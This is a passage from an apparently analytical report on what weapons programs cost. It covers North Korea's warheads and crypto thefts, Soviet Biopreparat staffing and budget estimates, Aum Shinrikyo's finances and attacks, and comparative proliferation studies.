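The number of weapons is as uncertain as the spending. In August 2026 South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the North had around 80 to 120 nuclear weapons, a day after President Trump said it had 57. Ahn later said he was citing a private research institute, not giving an official assessment, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*.

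The US Congressional Research Service and several other bodies estimate that North Korea has about 50 nuclear warheads. The highest recent estimate is 127 to 150, made in November 2025 by Lee Sang-kyu, who heads nuclear research at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (Jung 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*). Lee based his estimate on how much fissile material the known plants could have produced, not on a count of finished weapons, so it depends on assumptions about plants that no inspector has visited since 2009.

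Dividing KIDA's $1.6 billion by 50 warheads gives $32 million each, and dividing it by 150 gives about $11 million. Neither figure is the price of a North Korean weapon, because the total includes plants, research and six tests but not missiles. The cost estimate also barely changed after 2013, while the warhead estimates are from 2025 and 2026, so both figures leave out most later spending on expanding production.

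The cost estimate also depends on the number of warheads. Most of the warheads in Lee Sang-kyu's estimate (115 to 131) use enriched uranium, but KIDA's cost estimate includes only $200 to $400 million for enrichment. If North Korea really has 150 warheads, it has probably built more enrichment capacity than that sum would cover, and the true total is higher than $1.6 billion.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

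North Korea needs foreign currency for imported parts, and theft has become one of its largest sources. In March 2024 the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, with losses of about $3 billion. A government that the panel did not name said that cybertheft paid for 40 percent of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction.

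Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate the same month. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. In October 2025 the team reported that North Korea had stolen at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025, including about $1.65 billion in 2025. About $1.5 billion of this was taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, in a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea.

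The amounts stolen are the best-documented figures for North Korea's finances because cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. But attributing a theft to North Korea requires intelligence and technical evidence, most of which governments keep secret. The thieves also keep less than the reported value because launderers take a cut and exchanges freeze some of the money.

The claim that stolen money covers 40 percent of the weapons programs' cost does not establish what share of that money goes to weapons. The $3 billion stolen over seven years averages about $430 million a year. If the programs cost what ICAN estimates, 40 percent would be about $260 million a year, or some three-fifths of the stolen money. If all the stolen money went to weapons and covered 40 percent of the cost, the programs would cost more than $1 billion a year.

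Stolen money, like the donations for Israel's reactor, helps pay for a program but does not add to its cost. Still, the $2.8 billion stolen in 21 months is nearly twice KIDA's estimate of what North Korea spent on nuclear weapons in fifty years, and much of that estimate is for labor and materials that North Korea never had to buy with dollars.

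## Defectors' testimony on the Soviet Biopreparat program

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to the West in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. Both had been senior managers at Biopreparat, the civilian side of the Soviet biological weapons program. Their accounts contain much better information about its staff and buildings than about its spending.

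Biopreparat was officially a state enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972. It set up Biopreparat the following year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret order to create it to 1971, so the planning began before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

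Biopreparat ran about 40 research centers and plants and answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The Defense Ministry also had its own institutes, and the agriculture and health ministries and the Academy of Sciences did part of the work. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the whole program to stop in April 1992.

### What the defectors could have known

The military's records remain closed. Zilinskas writes that none of the officers who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Biopreparat's scientists learned what they knew of the military side from conversations with officers at work or while relaxing. Even managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. A manager like Alibek is therefore a good source on his own organization's staff and sites, but a weaker one on the total effort or its cost to the state.

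The program was also kept secret within the Soviet government. In slides published by the University of Maryland (2013), Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the program with Zilinskas, names only four people who knew everything about it in 1990, one of them the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1990 Alibek delivered the official denial, a response to an American and British protest, to a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". A memorandum describing the program to Gorbachev also contained some disinformation, so opening the archives might not settle every question.

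Alibek has also made claims that other experts reject. In his 1998 testimony he said a Soviet weapon very likely caused a disease outbreak among German troops in 1942, a claim Leitenberg calls spurious. Leitenberg also disputes Alibek's account of a long-range missile for biological weapons, saying American intelligence does not believe the missile existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* notes that some American experts have challenged Alibek's assessment of equipment at a site in Kazakhstan. By 1998 he was working for an American research contractor and warning Congress about the threat, which gave him some reason to stress the program's size.

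Other evidence supports the main outline of the defectors' accounts. American and British officials visited some of the sites between 1991 and 1994, and Leitenberg says the visits confirmed what the two governments had believed. The history that he and Zilinskas wrote also draws on interviews with other Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified documents, according to CISSM, a University of Maryland research center.

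### Counting the staff

Alibek gave the best-known figures. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, a 1998 statement to a congressional committee, he said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He described Biopreparat as over half of a program that involved more than 60,000 people. A year later, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker cited him for higher numbers in *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

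Three later sources give totals for the program: GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress; the Congressional Research Service; and an article by Luongo, Averre and colleagues in *Building a Forward Line of Defense* (2004).

| Source | Biopreparat | Whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek, 1998 | About 32,000 | Over 60,000 |
| Tucker, 1999 | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | About 70,000 |
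| GAO, 2000 | Not given | 60,000 |
| Congressional Research Service, 2002 | Not given separately | 60,000 for Biopreparat and four military institutes |
| Luongo and colleagues, 2004 | Roughly 40,000 | 60,000–65,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists, lower estimate | Not given separately | 35,000–42,000 |

Much of the agreement among these estimates comes from their reliance on Alibek. GAO credits its figure of 60,000 to Biopreparat's former deputy chief, a post Alibek held. Luongo and colleagues took their figure for the Defense Ministry's staff from Tucker's interview with Alibek. Their upper total of 65,000 traces back to an anonymous official, who may have relied on Alibek's debriefings.

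Tucker's figures do not quite add up to his total of 70,000. He gives 40,000 for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Defense Ministry and about 10,000 for the agriculture ministry, or about 65,000 in all. The Academy of Sciences had only hundreds, so other bodies, such as the health ministry's institutes, would have to account for more than 4,000. The difference between Alibek's 32,000 and Tucker's 40,000 for Biopreparat is harder to explain. Alibek may have left out people who worked for Biopreparat but did not report to him.

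The figures also conflict with an earlier article by Zilinskas, which called the military part of the program "larger and more important". By Tucker's count, Biopreparat had more than twice as many people as the Defense Ministry's institutes. Zilinskas may have meant the military's role, since it set the tasks and was Biopreparat's main customer. The two shared some personnel, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, so adding their headcounts may count some people twice.

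Even the lowest total is about nine times the 3,900 people who worked in the American biological program at its wartime peak.

### From staff to money

Neither Alibek's staff figures nor Zilinskas's 2016 study comes with a yearly budget. Multiplying the headcount by a cost per head gives a rough idea, but the choice of cost matters far more than the choice of headcount. Three costs are worth trying:

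- **$1,200 a year.** Tucker reported that senior scientists at the former weapons institutes earned an average of $100 a month in the late 1990s, when they were paid at all.
- **$4,800 a year.** Western governments paid former weapons scientists research grants of $400 to $700 a month in the 1990s, and this is the bottom of that range. It is also close to the average Soviet wage of the late 1980s, about 220 rubles a month, at the official exchange rate.
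- **$50,000 a year.** This is roughly what an experienced American scientist earned around 1990.

| Staff | At $1,200 each | At $4,800 each | At $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (Biopreparat, low) | $38 million | $154 million | $1.6 billion |
| 40,000 (Biopreparat, high) | $48 million | $192 million | $2.0 billion |
| 60,000 (whole program, low) | $72 million | $288 million | $3.0 billion |
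| 70,000 (whole program, high) | $84 million | $336 million | $3.5 billion |

The largest cost estimate is about 90 times the smallest. Differences in headcount account for a factor of about two, and differences in cost per head for a factor of more than 40. Agreement on the number of staff would therefore still leave a more than 40-fold range in the program's estimated cost.

The low column is almost certainly too low for the Soviet period, because it uses wages from after the ruble had collapsed. Its smallest figure, $38 million, is what the American Army's biological programs received in 1966, when a dollar bought more than three times as much as in the late 1980s. The high column is too high, because by Tucker's count fewer than a quarter of Biopreparat's employees were scientists or engineers, and the rest would not have earned a scientist's salary in any country.

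The middle column is the most reasonable of the three, but it covers only pay. If pay made up half of all spending, which is only a guess, the whole program would have cost about $580 to $670 million a year. Converting at the ruble's exchange rate is also as doubtful here as it was for the Soviet nuclear figures, so the dollar figure can show only the rough scale. At hundreds of millions of dollars a year, the program would have been much larger than the American biological program and much smaller than either superpower's nuclear program.

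### Civilian work as cover

Biopreparat's institutes had a different official explanation for each group. According to Leitenberg, the first explanation was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of its work was civilian so that local people would believe this. The second, for those who knew more, was that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance.

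Many others must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only someone very young could have failed to understand it. Still, if an investigator had interviewed staff at random, most could truthfully have said that nobody had told them they were making weapons.

This arrangement makes it hard to decide whose pay to count. Excluding 15 percent of Biopreparat's 40,000 employees leaves 34,000. The Federation of American Scientists says about half the staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes, and counting only the first group leaves 20,000. The two shares don't necessarily conflict, because some of the work on cures was probably military defense. Counting only those with the clearance, at Vector's rate, would leave fewer than 300 people, an absurdly low number for estimating cost.

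The program's civilian cover spread its spending across several organizations' accounts. Biopreparat came under the agency for the microbiological industry, and other parts of the program belonged to ministries that also handled farming and health. By the 1980s Biopreparat ran most Soviet biotechnology production, so its total budget would have included a great deal of spending on ordinary medicine. Some of its plants did no weapons work in peacetime but could switch to it if war was coming, so part of their cost was military even if they never made a weapon.

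Military money also paid for civilian science. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence in the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. Zilinskas credits him with much of the 1971 decision. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and used them to gain power and funds. He reportedly said that the leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. After the secret order of 1971, an open decree in 1974 promoted the same biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. Many laboratories must have served both purposes, so their costs are hard to divide between the two, as with the shared plants in France's accounts.

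GAO's investigators toured an animal breeding and testing center at Pushchino, near Moscow, which the Soviet Defense Ministry had built in 1989 for $18 million. The center belonged to a branch of the Academy of Sciences institute that now bears Ovchinnikov's name. Auditors of the Academy might have missed the cost of the building, and auditors of the Defense Ministry would have had to decide how much of it was for weapons. GAO does not say how it, or the institute, converted rubles to dollars.

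### What the program achieved

The program's clearest organizational success was secrecy. Leitenberg counts 18 years in which the Soviet Union violated the treaty without being caught. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik's account indicated that the effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The program also built a network of about 50 institutes, even though Soviet policy had suppressed genetics until 1964 and, Zilinskas writes, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s.

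To keep the program secret, each institute had two KGB departments that handled security, records and communications. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities closed the plant and moved its production to Kazakhstan, and officials denied the cause for more than a decade.

The program's results are disputed. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that it exceeded the Kremlin's highest hopes. Biopreparat was meant to create improved germs through genetic engineering, but Leitenberg says that everything the Soviet Union produced for its stockpile came from the older generation of weapons. The newer weapons had passed their tests by 1990, when the political system that had ordered them was failing. By his account, nearly two decades of spending on genetic engineering added nothing to the arsenal.

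He also argues that research and production went far beyond any plan for using the weapons. The available evidence doesn't show which country they were meant for or what kind of war they would be used in, and the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed could only offer educated guesses. If the military had no firm plan, he writes, the program was a procurement effort "run amok". No legislature reviewed it, and very few officials knew enough to question it. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the problem. According to Domaradskij, the military had considered closing the program in the late 1960s, before Biopreparat existed, because it was producing so little.

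Political leaders also struggled to stop the program. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing a timetable for destroying the stocks, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat obtained extensions into 1990. Yeltsin complained in 1992 that his deputies could not find out what was happening.

### What the United States paid afterward

When Russia cut the institutes' funding, many staff left. The bacterial research center at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28 percent of its scientists with doctorates. American officials worried that the remaining experts, many of them badly paid, would sell their skills to other governments.

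The United States allocated about $20 million between 1994 and 1999, mostly to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. GAO reported that the grants reached more than 2,200 people, including over 745 senior scientists. Divided evenly, the $20 million comes to about $9,000 each over six years. The United States planned to spend another $220 million from 2000 to 2004. The yearly figures that Luongo and colleagues collected add up to more than $310 million for those five years, though some went to chemical weapons scientists.

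Dismantling buildings cost less than employing people. The Congressional Research Service put the cost of dismantling the large plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, at about $10 million. Securing and repairing a research center so that people could work there safely cost $5 to $15 million. These sums are a poor guide to what the Soviet Union paid to build its sites, because demolition is much cheaper than construction and the American program covered only some of the sites.

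The United States spent roughly $330 million from 1994 to 2004, less than the middle estimate for a single year of the Soviet program. By 2000, American officials had gained access to more than 30 of the roughly 50 nonmilitary institutes, but the Defense Ministry's institutes stayed closed to them. Congress restricted spending at sites that American officials could not visit. GAO warned that the grants might help Russia keep its weapons infrastructure and its scientists' skills.

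## Criminal investigations of Aum Shinrikyo's finances and weapons spending

In 1995 Japanese police arrested about 400 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, including most of its leaders, and seized cash, notebooks and computer files. But the police were gathering evidence for murder trials, and nobody has published a full account of what the cult owned or what it spent on weapons.

### From yoga school to nerve agent

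Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher and acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in 1984 and renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. He preached that a world war would soon destroy Japan and that only his followers would survive. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes how the cult's leaders came to believe they should bring about the war themselves.

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and according to Bleek the cult spent millions of dollars on the campaign. Asahara won about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes. After the election the leaders largely gave up on legal methods, although they had already killed a disillusioned member in February 1989 and a lawyer, his wife and their baby son that November.

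In June 1994 cult members released sarin, a nerve agent, near a residence for court staff in Matsumoto, because Asahara expected a ruling against the cult in a property case. On 20 March 1995 they released it on trains in the Tokyo subway.

Sources differ on the number of victims. For the Matsumoto attack, the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* gives seven dead and over 500 injured, while Japan's Ministry of Justice, using criminal court records, gives eight dead and about 140 injured. For the Tokyo attack, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 dead and about 6,000 people who sought medical attention, while Jean Pascal Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Court figures for the injured tend to be low because prosecutors limited the charges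 to speed up the trials, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Other Violent Incidents*.

### Where the money came from

The best early source on the cult's income is *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report that the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations finished seven months after the subway attack. Its investigators interviewed former members and officials and saw some Japanese government documents. They admitted that much was still unknown, that most of the trials were unfinished and that, as far as they knew, no American official had questioned any of the defendants.

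The cult's first source of money was its members. Anyone who wanted to reach a higher state of consciousness had to give the cult everything they owned, from telephone cards to houses. The cult also sold religious goods and training. It charged $10,000 a month for headgear that was supposed to match the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and $20 for a small bottle of his bath water. The Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*, a reposted press article, reports that devotees also paid about ¥1 million, or $10,000, for a ritual involving blood.

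The cult ran ordinary businesses, including noodle restaurants, a fitness club, a babysitting firm and a chain of shops selling cheap computers. It also extorted money, and one community reportedly paid it $9.2 million to leave. Japanese officials concluded that it made and sold illegal drugs, but the Senate staff could not establish how much the drug sales brought in.

The computer business had by far the largest turnover of the cult's businesses. Japanese press reports, citing police, said the cult had paid more than $400 million to foreign companies in three years. About $300 million of that went to a Taiwanese supplier of computers and parts, and nearly $100 million to other computer companies. Almost all of the money bought stock for the cult's computer shops, so the total is not a measure of weapons spending.

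The shops' earnings after paying suppliers are much less clear. The Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account with few sources, says the computer company earned $23 million a year. If that figure is right and the company was buying more than $130 million worth of goods a year, the $23 million is too small to be sales and is probably profit.

Figures from after the attack have similar problems. The Cult Education Institute's *Police probe source of Aum funds*, another reposted article, reports a police estimate that the cult's 40 or so businesses had yearly sales of about ¥7 billion, double the 1997 figure. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* gives computer sales of more than $57.5 million for 1997 alone. At late-1990s exchange rates, that is roughly ¥7 billion, so this may be the 1998 total assigned to the wrong year.

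### Was the cult worth a billion dollars?

Most accounts say that Aum Shinrikyo had about $1 billion. The figure comes from a Japanese government estimate of more than ¥100 billion, which the Senate staff converted at ¥100 to the dollar. A press article on the 25th anniversary of the attack attributes the same figure to the Japanese police, who had estimated the cult's worth at ¥430 million in 1989. Other sources that give $1 billion are probably repeating the police estimate.

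| Source | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Crime Library | Over $150 million, apparently around 1993 | "One estimate", unnamed |
| History of War | $300 million to $1 billion | None given |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Over ¥100 billion, about $1 billion, in 1995 | Japanese government |
| Crime Library | Over $1 billion by the end of 1995 | Boasts by the cult's own finance officials |

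The low and high estimates may not measure the same thing. The Senate staff call the ¥100 billion "assets" in one chapter and "net worth" in another.

 The difference matters for a business that buys stock on credit, because assets include goods that it has not yet paid for.

The property investigators listed is hard to reconcile with the ¥100 billion estimate. If land and buildings made up most of that total, the 16 sites they found would have averaged several billion yen each, or tens of millions of dollars. The main complex was in a village at the foot of Mount Fuji, where land cannot have cost nearly that much. Police found ¥700 million in cash and 10 kilograms of gold in one building, together worth less than 1 percent of the estimate.

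The size of the cult's membership also casts doubt on the ¥100 billion figure. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan in 1995, so to raise that much from donations alone, it would have needed ¥10 million, or $100,000, from each. Some members gave houses, but most can't have had that much to give. Crime Library puts donations at $10 million a year. With the $23 million a year from computers, the cult's income would have been $33 million a year. At that rate it would have accumulated about $200 million over the six years from 1989, even if it had spent nothing.

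Two later events also cast doubt on the estimate. In February 1995, three weeks before the subway attack, members abducted an estate agent, the brother of a cult member, to extract money from him, and he died. A group with $1 billion in easily spendable money would have had little need to do that. After the attack, a Tokyo court declared the cult bankrupt, and its main successor group agreed to take on part of the debt. In April 2019, a Japanese court ordered that group to pay the ¥1.03 billion it still owed under the agreement. An estate of ¥100 billion could have covered that sum almost 100 times.

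Some of the money may have been hidden, and the buildings must have lost most of their value once the public knew what had gone on inside them, but an estimate of a few hundred million dollars is still easier to defend than a billion. Better evidence may no longer exist. Japan Today's *Tokyo court disposed of records linked to Aum cult dissolution order* reports that in 2006 the Tokyo District Court destroyed its file on the 1995 order dissolving the cult. Tax inspectors could not have supplied an earlier figure, since they first examined the cult only after the attack, according to the Cult Education Institute's *AUM's computer firms bankrolling cult*.

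### What went on weapons

Writers usually quote $10 million for the weapons work, which is the cost of the chemical plant at the Mount Fuji complex. Crime Library gives this figure without a source, and its origin is unclear. Bleek says only that the cult had "millions of dollars" and was willing to spend them on unconventional weapons.

A cost of $10 million is at least plausible. The U.S. Army's biological weapons plant cost about $90 million in the 1950s, and Iraq declared that building its main one cost $60 million, but both were larger, government-funded projects. The cult also had its own labor. Former members told the Senate staff that it recruited working-class followers to help build its factories.

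That labor is also probably the largest cost missing from the $10 million. The cult's "ministry" of science and technology, which ran the sarin work, reportedly had more than 300 members. Paying each of them $30,000 a year, a modest salary for a young Japanese scientist, would have cost $9 million a year, almost as much as the plant. The cult seems to have paid its live-in members little or nothing, so this cost would not appear in its accounts.

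The figure also leaves out the biological laboratories and the conventional weapons. More than 100 members worked on copies of a Russian rifle, and the cult bought a military transport helicopter. It also paid for a daily radio program in Russia, which cost $800,000 a year according to a press report, but the program was for recruiting. Claims about payments to one senior Russian official range from $500,000 to $100 million, which is too wide a range to use in an estimate, and the official denied helping the cult.

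The nuclear effort cost little. Senate investigators found from Australian police documents that in 1993 the cult bought a sheep farm in Australia for about $400,000 and eight mining leases for about $4,700 each. Bleek says the cult meant to look for uranium there. Together, the purchases cost less than a thousandth of the lowest reasonable estimate for Pakistan's first weapon. One leader's notebook contained a question about the price of a nuclear warhead, followed by several prices, but the Senate staff could not tell whether he had discussed a purchase with anyone.

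All of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work might have cost $20 to $40 million, counting labor at market wages. This is a guess based on an unsourced figure for the plant and an assumed salary. It would be 2 to 4 percent of $1 billion, or about 7 to 13 percent of $300 million. Saying that the group spent $1 billion on its weapons would therefore overstate the cost by a factor of at least 25.

### Results

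The cult tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to spread disease or toxins, but its biological program is not known to have harmed anyone. Bleek reports that some birds and pets may have died after one attempt, but that cult members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill.

The chemical program killed about 20 people in Matsumoto and Tokyo and injured thousands, but Asahara wanted far more casualties. According to the 1996 journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, the subway attack could have caused tens of thousands if the cult's work had been less crude.

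Most of the money seems to have gone on a sarin plant that the cult hardly used. Japanese courts dated the work on the plant from November 1993 to late December 1994, by which time it was almost complete. The cult stopped construction permanently in January 1995. A few weeks later, it hurriedly made a small batch of sarin for the subway attack.

### Why the cult did so badly

Richard Danzig, a former United States Secretary of the Navy, arranged the first detailed interviews about the biological program with Aum's leading members, some of whom were on death row. The results appeared in Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), *Aum Shinrikyo*, and in an expanded second edition the next year. Bleek worked on the early stages of that study, so his agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

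Danzig and Bleek both stress the importance of expertise. Asahara's followers included physicists, doctors and engineers, but very few had done the kind of work the weapons required. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological program, had trained in veterinary medicine and then virology, and had no practical experience with bacteria. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, which was much closer to his task. He reportedly joined because the cult had better laboratories than his university.

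At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can work from written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The need for this tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice, is one reason the chemical effort got further than the biological one. The cult also put more people and money into the chemical work after its first biological attempts failed, which may be another.

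Aum's organization added to its problems. Asahara divided the cult into 24 bodies modeled on the Japanese government, with ministries of defense, health and construction, but he made the important decisions himself. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological program in 1992 to his whims. About a dozen people in the inner circle both planned and carried out the attacks. They also got distracted, looking into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that could cause earthquakes.

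The leaders were also in too much of a hurry to check their work. They began large-scale production without evidence that their product was harmful, and when an attack had no effect they tried again or changed to something else. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Fear of the police led the cult to undo its own weapons work at least twice. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not restart the biological program until 1992. On 1 January 1995, a national newspaper published a report that alarmed the leaders, who ordered members to destroy the chemical stocks and disguise the nearly finished plant as a religious building.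 This took until the end of February, according to a former instructor at the army's chemical school whose account Japan's Cabinet Office published.

Bleek thinks the biological program had enough problems that if the cult had solved one, others would probably still have stopped it. It is therefore impossible to say which was decisive, but a lack of money does not seem to have been one of them.

### Legal protection and cautious policing

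In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognized Aum Shinrikyo as a religious corporation, after the cult had lobbied hard and its members had picketed the office that would decide. Recognition brought large tax breaks and, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, practical immunity from official oversight. Japan had adopted the law on religious corporations after World War II, under strong American influence, to prevent the state from persecuting religions again. The law barred officials from investigating a group's religious activities or doctrine, and they interpreted the ban to cover almost everything a recognized group did, including its businesses.

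Police could still investigate crimes, but they were reluctant to. In 1993 neighbors complained of a foul smell from a cult building in Tokyo. Officers visited and took samples, which nobody tested until after the subway attack. The chemical school instructor says that by the end of 1994 the police had six cases that could have justified a search, but doubted that these gave them legal grounds to search every site at once. After the newspaper report, some officers wanted to search immediately and others wanted more evidence. He thinks the cult's religious status made the police more hesitant. He was an army officer, so his knowledge of the police debate was probably secondhand.

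The cult also had members inside the police and the armed forces. Serving soldiers warned it of a raid planned for 20 March 1995, and the Senate staff concluded that this warning prompted the subway attack. The police had postponed the raid, but they searched the complex two days after the attack.

Recognition does more to explain why the cult had so much time than why it became violent. Senate staff traced its crimes back almost to the date of recognition, but according to the Ministry of Justice's chronology, members had killed one of their own six months before recognition. The cult was also already growing by then, and had about 4,000 members by 1989. But without its protected status, it would probably have faced a thorough investigation after the lawyer and his family disappeared, years before it built the plant. Even so, its leaders never fully trusted that protection, as their two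 hasty clear-outs show.

### Would a more competent group succeed?

Bleek warns that the cult's failures came as much from its own bungling as from the difficulty of biological weapons, and that a later group might be less inept. He also thinks failed attacks may be a sign of worse to come, because the cult kept going after every failure and no one punished it for the early ones. *CBRN Annotated Bib* notes that both sides of the argument about terrorism and unconventional weapons use the case. Skeptics point to how little the cult achieved with so much money, while others, such as The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018), stress that a private group made a nerve agent at all.

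The warning is more convincing for chemical weapons than for biological ones. The cult made sarin, and the attacks didn't kill more people largely because of haste and disorder, which a better-run group could avoid. Its biological program never got past the first stage, and Bleek himself lists several later stages at which it would probably have failed.

A more competent group would also need the advantages Aum Shinrikyo had. Aum spent five years on weapons, with hundreds of members to draw on, free labor, its own land and police who hesitated to enter it. Few groups could expect those advantages now, partly because of what Aum did. Japan keeps Aum's successor groups under surveillance. According to the Ministry of Justice, they had about 1,600 members in February 2025 and reported ¥67 million in cash, deposits and loans. That is less than a tenth of the cash police found in one Aum building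 in 1995.

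## Comparative studies of whether money held programs back

Iraq, Libya and Aum Shinrikyo all had money to spend on weapons, but none got the weapon it most wanted. Political scientists have studied whether that is typical, some by comparing statistics for many countries and others by examining a few programs closely.

The question is whether a shortage of money was a program's binding constraint, meaning that easing any other shortage would not have helped. Nearly every program could have used more money, so a tight budget doesn't settle the question. A project won't finish sooner by hiring more bomb designers if it is waiting for plutonium, or by buying more machines if it lacks trained engineers.

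The cleanest test would be to raise one program's budget and change nothing else, but nobody can run that experiment on past programs. A few signs can stand in for it:

- Work slows when the budget falls and speeds up when it recovers.
- Trained people sit idle because the program cannot pay for buildings or materials. Machines left in their crates because nobody can run them are a sign of the opposite.
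- Better-funded programs in similar countries do clearly better.
- Managers name money as the obstacle. This is weak evidence, because they are often talking to the people who set their budget, as the American Joint Chiefs were in 1958.

A weapons program can be short of money for political reasons. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes Egypt's nuclear weapons program of the 1960s. More money might have helped the program, but President Nasser kept its budget small, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. A former officer explained that "we didn't want to create heroes in the system".

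### Statistics on who sought the bomb and who got it

For *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that sorts countries into four categories by their progress toward a nuclear weapon. PNNL, an American government laboratory, lists these as not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Singh and Way used hazard models to estimate how a country's circumstances change its chance of taking the next step in a given year, and multinomial logit to estimate which category a country is likely to fall into.

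"The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation" (2004) found a strong association between nuclear proliferation and a country's level of economic development. Proliferation was also more likely where a country faced outside threats, had no great power promising to protect it and was poorly integrated into the world economy.

The finding on development is the best statistical evidence that resources matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of money. A more developed country has a larger tax base as well as more engineers, more factories and a better civil service. The association would look much the same if a shortage of engineers were the real constraint.

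Jo and Gartzke (2007) looked separately at which countries had a nuclear weapons program and which had nuclear weapons. They scored each country's industrial capacity on seven items, including metal production, electricity supply and experience with a research reactor. According to Sagan, they found a strong positive correlation between this score and starting a program. None of the seven items is a budget, so the score does not measure whether a country could pay for a program.

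Sagan's main objection is that the score leaves out fissile material, the hardest thing to get. Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb. South Africa also scored as less than fully capable, although it had already built six bombs.

The number of countries judged able to build nuclear weapons also depends on which requirements are included. Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 34 countries with the latent ability to build them in 1982. Richard Stoll later updated the list and counted 48 for 1992, but he had dropped Meyer's requirement that a country have its own uranium. By either count, far more countries had the ability than had weapons. Meyer concluded that political and military motives explained which countries went ahead. If so, the wealthy countries on his list that did not build the bomb had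 the means but lacked a reason.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, criticize these studies as a group because the dates when programs began and ended are ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether other dates would change their results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that so few countries have succeeded, about ten in all, that recoding a handful of events can reverse a finding.

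Joshua Pollack's *Bombs and Dollars* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017) compares the total economic output of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, in the year when each first tested a device or could have done so. In 1990 dollars, output ranged from $1.6 trillion for the United States in 1945 to $25 billion for North Korea in 2006 and $17 billion for Israel in 1967. Pollack used total output instead of income per person because a government can concentrate a whole country's resources on one project. India and China, which had very low income per person, rank above Britain and France in total output.

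Pollack concluded that resource levels "are not the key". His list shows that a small economy can be enough, but it contains only successes, so it can't show how many equally small economies tried and failed. Economic output also doesn't measure how much a government was willing to spend.

### Management, institutions and scientists

Case studies can get closer to causes, because they follow decisions over time. In his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans set out to explain why later nuclear programs did worse than earlier ones. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews, gives his figures. All seven countries that tried to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, after an average of seven years. Only three of the ten that have tried since 1970 succeeded, and they took an average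 of 17 years.

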